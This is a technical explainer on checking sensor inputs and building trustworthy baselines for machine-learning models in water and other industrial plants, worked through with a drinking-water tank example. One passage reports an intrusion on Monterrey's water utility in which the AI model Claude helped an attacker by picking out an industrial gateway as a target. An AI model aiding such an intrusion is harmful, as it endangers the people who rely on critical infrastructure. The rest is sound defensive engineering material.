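# Verifying the inputs of machine-learning models used in industrial control

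## What operational models take in and how those inputs go wrong

Input verification means checking the data a machine-learning model receives before the model's output influences anything. In industry, most of that data comes from sensors. Power grids, waterworks and factories use machine-learning models to forecast demand, find failing equipment early, recommend settings and, in some plants, change those settings without waiting for a person. A model has no information about the current state of the plant except its inputs, so if the level sensor in a water tank reads half a metre low, even a faultless model computes its output for a water level half a metre below the real one.

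Engineers can protect those numbers by comparing arriving values with a baseline, which is a protected record or model of how the plant's data behave in normal operation. They can also establish provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Both methods start with knowing how a plant produces its data.

### A plant and its layers

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. A sensor turns a physical quantity such as pressure or flow into a signal. An actuator turns a signal into motion, such as opening a valve or starting a pump. The controller between them is most often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its sensors many times a second, runs a fixed program and sets its actuators accordingly. The plant stores its sensor measurements, often for years,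 in a database called the historian. Each item in the historian is a reading, one timestamped value from a sensor or data feed. An operational model is a machine-learning model whose output informs or drives the control of a physical process.

A single tank storing drinking water for a small town can show most of what can go wrong. The figures are invented but ordinary. The tank's floor measures 100 square metres, and an overflow pipe sits 5.00 metres above it. A pump fills the tank at up to 120 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws from 20 cubic metres an hour at night to 150 at the evening peak. The tank has an inflow meter, an outflow meter and a level sensor. An operational model schedules the pump using those three sensors and an hourly demand forecast, which the utility buys from an outside firm. The schedule should use cheap night-time electricity and keep the level between 1.00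 and 4.70 metres.

Since water neither appears nor vanishes inside the tank, the three sensors have to agree with one another:

change in level (metres per hour) = (inflow − outflow) ÷ 100

With 90 cubic metres an hour coming in and 60 going out, the level should rise by 0.30 metres in an hour.

Models can operate at almost any level of a plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts them by the widely accepted Purdue Model, which divides a plant into numbered layers from the machinery up to the offices. The table sorts them the same way and adds the tank.

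| Layer | What stands there | Examples of models | At the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | None as a rule; this layer supplies the data | Flow meters, level sensor, pump |
| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing | The PLC that reads the sensors and switches the pump |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the SCADA software (supervisory control and data acquisition) behind them | Early detection of equipment trouble | The screen that shows the level |
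| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production-management systems | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators | The historian and the pump-planning model |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Workflow tools, large language models, joint analysis of plant and office data | The feed that brings in the demand forecast |

The harm a bad input does depends partly on whether the model advises or acts. An advising model displays "start the pump at 22:00" on a screen, and an operator decides whether to do it. An acting model sends the start command directly to the controller, much as flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the aircraft's tail stabilizer in response to false readings from one sensor. CISA urges caution with models that directly influence control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends limiting such control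 unless a person stays in the loop.

That person is a weaker safeguard against bad inputs than against bad reasoning. An operator who doubts the model's advice will look up the tank level, but the screen may well show the same false reading that the model received. CISA's training advice addresses this more directly. It says staff should learn to check a model's output against alternative sensors, which the agencies say include human senses. For example, someone could climb the tank's ladder and check the level by eye.

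### One level reading on its way to the model

Suppose the water is 3.20 metres deep. This value passes through seven stages before the planning model uses it, and each stage can introduce a different kind of error.

The sensor is a pressure gauge at the tank floor. Water 3.20 metres deep adds about 31.4 kilopascals to the pressure of the air. The gauge sends out a current that rises in proportion to the level, from 4 milliamps for an empty tank to 20 at 5.00 metres, so a level of 3.20 metres gives 14.24. Silt can settle over the opening and dull the response. The gauge also needs a thin tube to the outside air so that it can subtract atmospheric pressure. If moisture plugs the tube, a fall of 1 kilopascal in air pressure lowers the reading by 10 centimetres even though the water level hasn't changed. A cut cable is easier to detect because the current drops to zero, which no working sensor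 of this type sends. This is a large part of why the scale starts at 4 milliamps.

The controller measures the current, turns it into a whole number (17,695, on the scale from 0 to 27,648 that Siemens controllers use) and converts that to metres using a setting that somebody typed in. If a technician replaces the gauge with one whose 20 milliamps stand for 6.00 metres but leaves the controller's setting at 5.00, every reading will be one-sixth too low, and 3.20 metres will read as 2.67. Technicians can also force a fixed value into a controller during maintenance and forget to release it. An intruder who reaches the controller with the manufacturer's own configuration software can deliberately make the setting wrong or force a value.

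A supervisory computer then fetches the value over the plant network. Many plants still use Modbus, a 1979 protocol whose original form has no way to verify who sent a message. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), from the trade publication Help Net Security, reports that the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus registers, the numbered memory cells of a controller, between September and November 2025. The requests went to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. The attempts to write to registers, which would change the stored numbers, all came from one machine and covered 27 to 122 registers at a time. Accidental network errors tend to be either obvious or invisible. Modbus usually carries a decimal number in two halves, and a receiver that joins them in the wrong order turns 3.20 metres into about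 minus 108 million. A dropped connection often leaves the last good value on the screen.

Data historians commonly save space by storing a new value only when it differs enough from the last. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, a tank that rises 0.30 metres an hour yields one stored value every ten minutes, and smaller movements are not recorded. Some historians stamp each value with their own clock on arrival, so a network delay makes the timestamp late. Many attach a quality flag (good, bad or uncertain) to each value, but the flag is lost when somebody exports the data. Anyone with write access to the database can also alter stored values.

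The next step is unit conversion. The planning model works in volumes, so a reading of 3.20 metres becomes 320 cubic metres. Converting flows is riskier because a wrong value can look normal. A flow of 90 cubic metres an hour equals 25 litres a second. If a software update switches the inflow meter to litres a second and nobody adjusts the conversion, the model receives 25 instead of 90, and 25 cubic metres an hour is an ordinary flow for a pump at low speed.

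Resampling puts all inputs on the same timestamps, for example one every 15 minutes. This is usually done by averaging, which can hide sensor faults. If a loose contact sends a level reading of 3.20 metres to zero for one minute in fifteen, the fault is obvious in the raw data, but the average is a plausible 2.99 metres, 21 centimetres too low. Time zone errors can also misalign inputs at this step. If the software reads a forecast in universal time as Central European summer time, the evening peak appears two hours too early.

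The last stage fills gaps, since most models cannot run with an input missing. The simplest method repeats the last known value. If the level signal fails at 3.20 metres while the pump is off and the town is drawing 60 cubic metres an hour, the tank will be down to 1.40 metres three hours later. The model still receives 3.20, which gives no indication that the pump is needed. Interpolation, which draws a straight line across the gap, gives better results on stored data, but it needs a value from after the gap, which is not yet available in live operation. A model trained on interpolated history therefore receives data filled by a different method once it goes into service.

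The current of zero, the quality flag and the original timestamp are the plainest signs of trouble, and conversion, averaging and filling erase them one after another. A check close to the sensor can therefore use the most evidence, but it cannot catch mistakes that the conversion software makes afterwards, so the plant also needs to check the values that enter the model. CISA tells operators to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components. To be useful in an investigation, that log must record the number the model received, which may differ from the number in the historian.

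### Four causes of a bad input

Bad inputs have four causes. A fault is an equipment failure, such as a plugged tube or a loose contact. A processing error occurs when configuration or software corrupts a sound measurement, for example through a wrong range setting or a mistaken unit. Drift is a lasting change in normal readings caused by ageing, seasons, maintenance or new settings. In manipulation, someone deliberately replaces true readings with false ones, which security researchers call false-data injection, or alters stored data.

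Drift is the awkward case because the readings may be correct. When a new housing estate raises the town's evening peak from 150 to 180 cubic metres an hour, the outflow meter still works properly, but the model is out of date. Drift can also come from an ageing gauge whose readings shift by two centimetres a year and so slowly become false.

For a plant, it is more useful to treat an upstream change of units as a processing error than as drift. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner bodies, lists such a change as a cause of drift, with miles becoming kilometres as the example. The guidance gives regular retraining on the latest data as one remedy for drift. However, a model retrained on a record that mixes litres a second with cubic metres an hour would learn the error, which can be removed by correcting one line of conversion code.

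A level reading of 2.80 metres from a tank filled to 3.20 metres could have any of the four causes, and the reading alone is not enough to identify which. Depending on the cause, the plant may need to replace the gauge, correct the software, update the baseline or respond to an intruder. NSA suggests the speed of the change as a first clue for telling drift from attack, but a failing cable also causes an abrupt change.

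Manipulation is probably the rarest cause of bad inputs, but it does happen. The security firm Kaspersky listed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations for the second quarter of 2026, and Help Net Security reports that only a handful reached the machinery. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has been connecting to exposed controllers in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The group needs no software flaw because the controllers accept its connections. The FBI found that these intrusions led to manipulated data on operators' displays.

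Help Net Security argues that such attacks have stayed rare because few people know the process well enough. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but learning which value will do damage takes years in an industry. The same article describes an intrusion that suggests this protection is weakening. An attacker was looking for data to steal from the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, when the AI model Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attempt to get through it failed. If such help becomes common, plants should expect false readings chosen with knowledge of the process, such as a level and two flows that balance at the tank.

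A bad reading, whatever its cause, can do harm twice. On arrival, it spoils the model's output. If the historian stores the reading and someone later uses that data to train a model or build a baseline, it does harm again. This second harm is called contamination.

### Three questions about one reading

Three separate questions apply to any reading: whether it is plausible, whether it came unaltered from the stated source, and whether it is true. Engineers check plausibility by comparing the reading with the baseline and with other sensors. They check its source and integrity with cryptography, for example through a digital signature, a code that the sender makes with a private key and that anyone holding the public key can check. Whether the reading is true depends on the water in the tank, and a reading can pass both checks and still be false.

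A reading from the tank can pass the first two tests and fail the last. Suppose a technician recalibrates the level gauge and sets its zero point while 0.40 metres of water still stands over it. The gauge now reads 0.40 metres low at every level, so a true level of 3.20 metres appears as 2.80, well inside the normal range. With 90 cubic metres an hour coming in and 60 going out, the reading still climbs by 0.30 metres an hour, as the balance equation requires, because the equation constrains only changes in level, which a constant offset doesn't affect. If the gauge also signs each reading and nobody interferes with it on the way, the signature is valid too.

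The planning model is allowed to fill the tank to 4.70 metres. When the gauge reads 4.60, the water is actually at 5.00, the height of the overflow pipe. From then on the reading stays at 4.60 although the meters show more water coming in than going out. This mismatch triggers the balance check's alarm, but only after the spill has begun. An independent level measurement, such as a float switch near the top of the tank, would have caught the gauge's error earlier.

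True readings can also fail verification. If a water main bursts, the outflow meter may jump to 400 cubic metres an hour. The reading is true and comes from the right meter, but it is far outside any baseline of normal operation, so software that silently discards implausible values would discard an urgent reading. A true reading can also fail a check of its origin, for instance because the certificate that ties a key to its device has expired.

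NSA similarly cautions that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured notes on the origin and editing of a media file, give context that helps to judge authenticity but do not establish that the content is true. A signature likewise helps to judge whether a level reading is authentic, but does not establish that it is correct.

### The first task: an input inventory

Operators need to know what a model's inputs are before they can check them. CISA asks operators to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them. An input inventory extends that list by recording every input to each model, along with its source, its path, an independent cross-check, the consequence if the input is wrong, and the delay the plant can tolerate.

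The tolerable delay in a level reading depends on how quickly the tank could overflow or run too low. At the upper limit of 4.70 metres, the tank has room for another 30 cubic metres. At night the pump can bring in 120 cubic metres an hour while the town takes 20, so the tank would fill in 18 minutes. If the outlet begins to draw air at 0.50 metres, the lower limit of 1.00 metre leaves 50 cubic metres, which would last 20 minutes at the evening peak with the pump off. Level readings should be no more than about five minutes old, to leave time to notice a problem and switch the pump.

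Faults in the demand forecast are far easier to tolerate. If it predicts evening demand of 100 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 150 for three hours, the tank ends up 1.50 metres lower than planned. That is a serious error, but the level sensor shows it as it develops. A late forecast does little harm because yesterday's still covers most of the day.

| Input | Source | Path to the model | Independent cross-check | Consequence if wrong | Tolerable delay |
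|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Pressure gauge at the tank floor | Controller, plant network, historian, conversion to volume, 15-minute average | Float switch near the top with its own cable and alarm; a person with a dipstick | Overflow, or an empty tank and air in the mains | 5 minutes |
| Inflow | Flow meter on the feed pipe | Same controller, network and historian; conversion to cubic metres an hour; 15-minute average | Electricity use of the pump, from the power meter | Wrong filling time; a failed pump goes unnoticed | 15 minutes |
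| Outflow | Flow meter on the outlet pipe | Same as inflow | Sum of the district meters in the town; pressure in the main | A burst main goes unnoticed; the record of past demand is wrong | 10 minutes |
| Demand forecast | Outside firm's model, which uses weather and past demand | Firm's server, internet, office network, conversion of units and time zone | Measured outflow on the same weekday in earlier weeks | Pump runs at the wrong hours; tank low before the evening peak | 6 hours |

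The table shows a design flaw. The level reading can be at most five minutes late, but the model receives it as a 15-minute average. If one value is missed, the model goes half an hour without fresh data, and the tank can overflow in less time than that. Either the model needs more frequent level readings or something other than the model has to stop the pump. The outflow reading has a milder form of the same problem. A burst that draws 400 cubic metres an hour would take a tank at 3.20 metres down to the outlet in about 40 minutes, and the averaging uses up a good part of that time.

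The cross-check column is the hardest to fill honestly. The balance equation lets a utility check each of the tank's sensors against the other two. This check is easy and worth having, but it shows only that some reading is off, not which one. All three readings also pass through the same controller, network and historian. A wrong setting in the controller can distort them together, and an intruder there can alter all three so that they still balance. A cross-check is independent only to the extent that it avoids the equipment, cables and software that the original reading uses, which is why the table lists the float switch, the power meter and the district meters. If a small utility has no such device for some input, it is better to leave that cell empty than to enter a second copy of the same signal.

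The utility knows little about the forecast's path beyond its own end. It cannot inspect the weather data or the firm's model, so the source column can list only the firm's name and the contract. NSA suggests that buyers consider asking suppliers for formal certification of their data.

### What the agencies ask for

NSA's May 2025 guidance, one of the two guidance documents from that year, covers data for AI systems in general. It recommends ten practices, including tracking provenance in a signed, append-only database, using cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if the data change) to detect alteration in storage or transit, signing data and every later revision, restricting access, encrypting data, and reassessing risks regularly. It also discusses three areas of risk at length: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Much of the detail concerns text and images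 collected from the web, where an attacker can buy expired domains and poison some datasets for as little as $60. That part is of no use to a water utility, but the advice on hashes, signatures and provenance applies to a plant's data historian with little change.

CISA's December document on industrial plants sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes. Besides the inventory and the logging of inputs and outputs, the agencies ask operators to maintain a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, and to prefer designs that push data out of the OT network over those that give outsiders persistent access to it.

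Neither document provides thresholds or a worked method for checking a live reading. NSA leaves the interval between checks to the particular system and application. CISA's most concrete numbers are for a fictional generator whose operator wants 30 days' warning of failures, 25% less downtime and data collection that stays under 80% of network bandwidth. The example gives no figure for false alarms, but they should be rare and come with enough context for operators to act on them without tiring of them. Omitting thresholds is defensible, since a limit that suits a tank with 18 minutes to spare would be useless on a power grid, where trouble can spread in seconds. However, an operator who follows both documents exactly still has to choose the checks.

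Most methods come from academic research, which relies heavily on three datasets. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) comes from a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design and covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks. WADI (Water Distribution), from a neighbouring testbed at the same university, covers fourteen normal days and two with attacks. HAI, from South Korea, combines real boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with a simulation of power generation. Researchers staged the attacks in all three, so the datasets are much better for testing whether a method detects manipulation than whether it detects drift or processing errors.

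### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty. The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For factory machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

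Two of the Act's articles concern inputs. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that a deployer (an organisation that uses a system) that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must monitor the system in operation. The duty on input data is worded in terms of suitability and does not mention proof of origin, and it is debatable how far the utility controls the data in a forecast from an outside firm. Technical standards could make these duties concrete, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October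 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

Fewer models count as high-risk than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Under its recitals, systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation do not fulfil a safety function. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), reads the Commission's draft guidelines as also requiring the operator to be formally designated a "critical entity". On that reading, the same model may be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

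The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI system that works as a pressure sensor in the water supply as an example of a high-risk system. It does not classify demand forecasting for the electricity grid as high-risk, provided that separate systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction of this model could affect grid stability, but excludes it because it sees no direct link between the model and the potential harm.

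On that reading, the tank's planning model probably falls outside the high-risk class as long as a separate float switch guards against overflow, and the bought-in forecast almost certainly falls outside it too. An AI system that estimated the level for the overflow protection itself would probably be high-risk. The legal class is a poor guide to which inputs need checking, because a wrong forecast can leave the town short of water whether or not the model is legally high-risk. The consequence column of the inventory is a better basis for ranking the inputs.

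## Recording a baseline that can be trusted

Once a utility has ranked a model's inputs, it needs a baseline to compare them with. A level of 2.80 metres in the tank is normal after the evening peak but unusual after a night of pumping, and the utility needs a record of past nights to tell the difference. The baseline can be a page of limits or a neural network trained on a year of data, but any mistake in it will affect every later check. If the gauge read 0.40 metres low while the utility recorded the baseline, readings with the same error will pass the checks.

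### What goes into a baseline

The simplest baseline is a list of limits. The tank's level cannot go below zero or above 5.00 metres, and it can change only as fast as water flows in or out. A fall of 10 centimetres in one minute would take a net outflow of 600 cubic metres an hour, four times the evening peak, so such a reading is almost certainly false. Setting these limits takes data sheets and somebody who knows the plant, but no historical data. For tighter, seasonal limits, *Outlier Detection Test Best Practices* (Bosworth, Koohafkan and colleagues, 2026), a guide for California's water-quality monitoring stations, recommends at least a year of cleaned data, with very wet and very dry years included if possible. A new station, which has no such data, starts with the sensor's own range. The guide also recommends an alarm for repeated identical values, a common symptom of a dead sensor.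 At the tank, that check has to run before the readings reach the historian, which ignores changes under 5 centimetres and so records flat stretches even when the sensor is working.

Expected timing takes only slightly more work to record. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, describes rules on the order of events and the delays between them. At the tank, a level reading should arrive every minute, and the inflow should rise within seconds of the pump starting. A few weeks of data with their original timestamps are enough.

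Relations between sensors come next, and the tank's balance equation is one. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, extract such relations automatically from a clean record. Their software fits changes in tank level to the flow meters by regression and keeps an equation if it explains at least 60% of the variation. It also pairs each pump or valve with the flow it causes. The difference between a reading and the value the baseline predicts is the residual, and each relation gets a tolerance calculated on separate clean data:

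tolerance = 1.5 × the residual size that 99.9% of clean readings stay within

If 99.9% of the tank's 15-minute level changes fall within 2 centimetres of the prediction, the tolerance is 3 centimetres. This tolerance equals 3 cubic metres every 15 minutes, so the check would miss a leak of less than 12 cubic metres an hour.

Relations can cover only what a plant's meters measure. On SWaT, five relations covered 12 of 35 recorded attacks. Nine relations covered 20, but the researchers got nine by loosening their settings after the first five had missed a ten-hour attack. On WADI, where much of the water consumption has no meter, the software found no reliable tank balance, and its relations covered 3 of 14 attacks.

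Finding relations is easier than choosing among them. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports about 4.5 million rules from seven days of normal SWaT data, because the method accepted any combination that occurred even once. An engineer then has to work out which rules reflect the physics of the plant and which are coincidences. *INVARLLM* (2024) instead uses a large language model to draft equations from the plant's documentation and cite the page that supports each group of sensors, which gives the engineer a short list to test on recorded data.

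Many rules hold only in one operating mode, a distinct normal state of the plant such as start-up, full load or cleaning. For example, zero inflow is normal when the pump is off but alarming when it is on. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) therefore separates relations that depend on the plant's state from those that always hold. A baseline can store a typical value and a spread for each sensor in each mode. The median is a safer typical value than the mean. If one false zero sits among nine readings near 3.20 metres, the median barely changes, but the mean falls and the standard deviation grows so much that the zero is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, and a limit of three would not flag it.

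The most detailed baseline is a model that predicts each reading from the others or from recent history. Many of these models are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings into a few numbers and then reconstruct the readings from them. After training on normal data, they reconstruct familiar readings well but unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the residual. They can detect patterns that nobody has written down, but they rarely show an operator why an alarm went off.

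| Content | Example at the tank | Data needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and rates of change | Level between 0 and 5.00 metres | None at first; a clean year for seasonal limits | Process knowledge |
| Timing | One level reading a minute | A few weeks with original timestamps | Knowledge of the network and controllers |
| Relations | Level change matches net inflow | Days to weeks, with every relevant flow metered | A process engineer and basic statistics |
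| Statistics by mode | Usual outflow on summer evenings | A year, with a label for each mode | Operators to label modes, an analyst |
| Predictive model | Expected level given flows, hour and season | Months to years covering every mode | A machine-learning specialist and the operators |

### From raw record to baseline

The recording period should include every season and every way the plant runs. In *Exploratory Analysis of Time-Series Data*, a guide for US water utilities, Allgeier and Umberg (2016) show that the average and variability of chlorine and conductivity at a single monitoring point differed between February and August. A baseline recorded in only one of those months would cause false alarms in the other.

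Rare modes need separate attention. Nijsse and colleagues cut the first six hours of the SWaT record because the plant was still starting up. This made the experiment cleaner, but a plant that did the same would get false alarms at every restart, when its operators are busiest. Waiting for enough examples is often impractical. By the usual rule of thumb, a reliable mean and standard deviation require about thirty values, and collecting them would take fifteen years for a tank cleaned twice a year. For such modes, an engineer should set the limits by hand from the work procedure. CISA likewise warns that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data and asks plants to draw on their operators' knowledge.

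Staff then have to confirm that the recording period contained only normal operation. Allgeier and Umberg suggest comparing the readings with instrument maintenance records, communication faults, work orders, customer complaints and a calendar of large local events. The instrument technician, the network operator and the data analyst each know something the others don't. If a main burst in May, the affected hours don't belong in the baseline but are worth keeping as test data. The utility should also review remote logins and changes to controller settings.

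An intrusion, however, does not appear in work orders. According to figures from the security firm Dragos, cited by Nijsse and colleagues, ransomware groups stayed inside operational networks for an average of 42 days in 2025. A utility that waits two or three months before accepting a recording allows time for such an intrusion to be discovered.

Independent measurements reveal errors that do not show in the logs. For the tank, these are dipstick readings at low, middle and high water. A wrong zero point gives the same error at all three levels, while a wrong range setting gives an error that grows with the level. A gauge that reads one-sixth low, for example, is off by 17 centimetres at 1.00 metre and by 78 centimetres at 4.70 metres. Automatic fitting would hide the range error. The level should rise by 0.0100 metres for each cubic metre of net inflow, but a regression on the faulty record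 would give 0.0083 and fit just as well. The equations that Nijsse and colleagues fit also contain a constant term, which absorbs unmetered losses and sensor bias, so a leak during the recording would count as normal operation. Someone therefore has to compare the fitted numbers with the drawings.

Relations that pass this comparison can screen the rest of the record. Nijsse and colleagues reject a batch of training data if more than 1% of its rows break a relation. The highest rate in an untampered batch was 0.51%, and on SWaT the rule rejected every batch in which the researchers had shifted pump states relative to flows. It did not reject genuine readings that they had cut up and reordered, because each piece was still physically consistent.

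Part of the clean data should be kept out of training and used only to set alarm thresholds. A detector is the program that turns readings or residuals into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It fits its training data more closely than new data, so a threshold set on the training data would be too low. Holding out whole weeks is better than holding out random readings, because random readings are nearly identical to training readings taken a minute earlier or later.

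The size of this reserve limits the false-alarm rate, the share of normal readings that a detector flags. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work with a score that compares a new reading with *n* held-back ones:

p = (1 + number of held-back readings that look at least as unusual) ÷ (1 + *n*)

A detector that raises an alarm when p is at most 1% will flag at most 1% of normal readings. At one reading a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day. With 99 held-back readings, p can't fall below 1%, so no stricter setting is possible. Limiting false alarms to one a week takes about 10,000 held-back readings, or seven days of data. But the formula assumes that readings are independent, and successive tank levels are nearly identical, so the utility should hold back several times as much.

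Anomalies in the held-back data usually raise a detector's threshold, so it misses more anomalies but doesn't produce extra false alarms. In image tests with 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, Bashari and colleagues measured an actual rate of 0.4%, and the detector found about half as many outliers as it did with clean data. Deleting the 5% most suspicious items raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, because many of them were normal. When people inspected the 50 most suspicious items and deleted only the confirmed outliers, detection recovered to about 90% of the clean result.

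The same caution applies to fully automatic cleaning. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) track how well an autoencoder rebuilds each data point early in training and delete the points whose progress is unusual. This improved detection scores by an average of 11.2% across eight models and ten datasets. But the method treats every rare pattern as harmful, so it could delete the data from the tank's half-yearly cleaning. An operator should therefore review the points the software flags and decide which to delete.

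The finished baseline consists of the data, the list of excluded periods with reasons, the model and the thresholds. The utility gives it a version number, signs it and stores it where ordinary users of the historian cannot write. Whoever revises it later signs the new version. NSA wants a certificate check on the database before every training run, and if the check fails, the run should be aborted and a full audit carried out. CISA adds that plants should know how vendors access the data, especially from abroad or through a cloud service. A signature protects the baseline only after signing, so the utility should clean the data before signing it and take the same care with later updates.

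### Commissioning data or recent data

A utility can take its baseline from the weeks when the plant was new or from the past year. At commissioning, technicians have just calibrated the instruments, engineers are watching, and there has been little time for sensors to drift or intruders to get in. But a few weeks of data don't cover all the seasons, and the town's demand may not yet have reached its full level. Data from the past year show the plant as it runs today, including any faults that have developed.

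Old records can go out of date quickly. Normal readings from SWaT's chemical analysers moved by 18 standard deviations between recordings, and Nijsse and colleagues left those sensors out of their detector. Physical relations change far more slowly, since the tank's floor will still measure 100 square metres in twenty years. It therefore makes sense to take the relations from commissioning data and drawings, take demand patterns from the past year, and check the recent record against the old relations before using it. If nobody kept the commissioning data, the utility can recalibrate every sensor and record a few weeks of closely supervised operation.

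### What contamination does to eleven detectors

Even a careful utility may let some false data through. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much contaminated training data harms eleven detectors on SWaT. The researchers trained each detector on normal readings, then again on contaminated data, and tested it on data they had not altered.

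The experiments contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds attack readings labelled "normal", as might happen when somebody exports the wrong dates from a historian. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. Feature noise adds random errors to some existing readings, with a typical size of 15% of each sensor's standard deviation. Contamination amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the clean training set, and each configuration was run three times, for a total of 429 runs.

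The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack) and recall (the share of attack readings that the detector flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 100 readings are attacks and a detector flags 90 readings, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.84. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Attacks make up 12.14% of the readings in the pool that most of the detectors share, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of about 0.22.

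| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in rebuilding a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density around a reading compared with that around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| AE | Error in rebuilding a single reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
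| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | What remains after the main joint patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each sensor's value in a histogram | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| IForest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre calculated without extreme values | 0.726 | 0.126 |

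Some of the detectors that performed best on clean data were also the most fragile. With 1% of randomly injected attack data, LSTM-AE fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335 and ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305. In their worst runs, LOF, KNN and ABOD ended near 0.2, no better than an alarm that never stops. PCA lost at most 0.045 and SVM at most 0.068. Feature noise hardly affected any detector, but the researchers tested only small random errors, not a steady offset like the one in the tank's gauge.

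Methods based on near neighbours fail first because a few attack readings in the training data are enough to make them miss an attack. An attack on SWaT produces a long run of similar readings. KNN trained on a sample of 50,000 readings, so at 1% contamination the sample held roughly 500 attack readings, or about 14 for each attack on average. A later reading from the same attack then has five close neighbours and passes as normal. PCA fits one set of patterns to the whole training set, and 1% of the readings barely shifts them. LSTM-AE can also fail, because a large network can memorise the attack sequences and rebuild them as well as normal ones.

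Contamination therefore does most harm when later anomalies resemble it. *IMPACT* (2026) also found, in tests with 2 to 10% contamination, that models failed to flag anomalies similar to those in their training data. The detector in *COMET* (2026) held up on four of five datasets with up to 25% contamination, even though it averages distances to several neighbours. This contrary result fits the same explanation, because the contaminating anomalies were synthetic and the training data therefore probably held few close copies of the test anomalies.

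The test split may exaggerate the losses for the same reason. For every detector except LSTM-AE, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random, so an injected attack reading could have been recorded one second before a test reading. The next attack on a real plant would rarely match an earlier one so closely. The split also inflates the scores of neighbour methods on clean data, because normal test readings have near-copies in the training data. The shared pool contains 449,919 readings, the same number that *SRLR* (2025) gives for SWaT's attack days alone, which suggests that most detectors learned "normal" from the pauses between attacks.

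Other limits make the stable detectors look safer than they are. The study used one dataset and no optimised attack, and it cites earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors. It also set thresholds with labelled attacks, which few plants have. A steady F1 does not rule out a blind spot either. When Nijsse and colleagues contaminated a shared model so that it would miss chosen attacks, recall on those attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points while overall F1 did not fall. PCA's recall on SWaT was 0.69, but the ten-hour attack accounts for nearly two-thirds of all attack readings, so a detector could reach a recall above 0.6 by catching that attack alone.

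### Choosing a detector for an imperfect record

On clean data, LSTM-AE's F1 score is 0.07 higher than PCA's. With 1% of injected attack data, it is 0.33 lower than PCA's worst result. Judged on F1 alone, LSTM-AE is the better choice only where the chance of such contamination is below about one in six. In a year of data, 1% is nearly four days of attack data labelled as normal. That is unlikely in a record that staff have checked against logs and a dipstick, but quite possible in an old export that nobody has examined.

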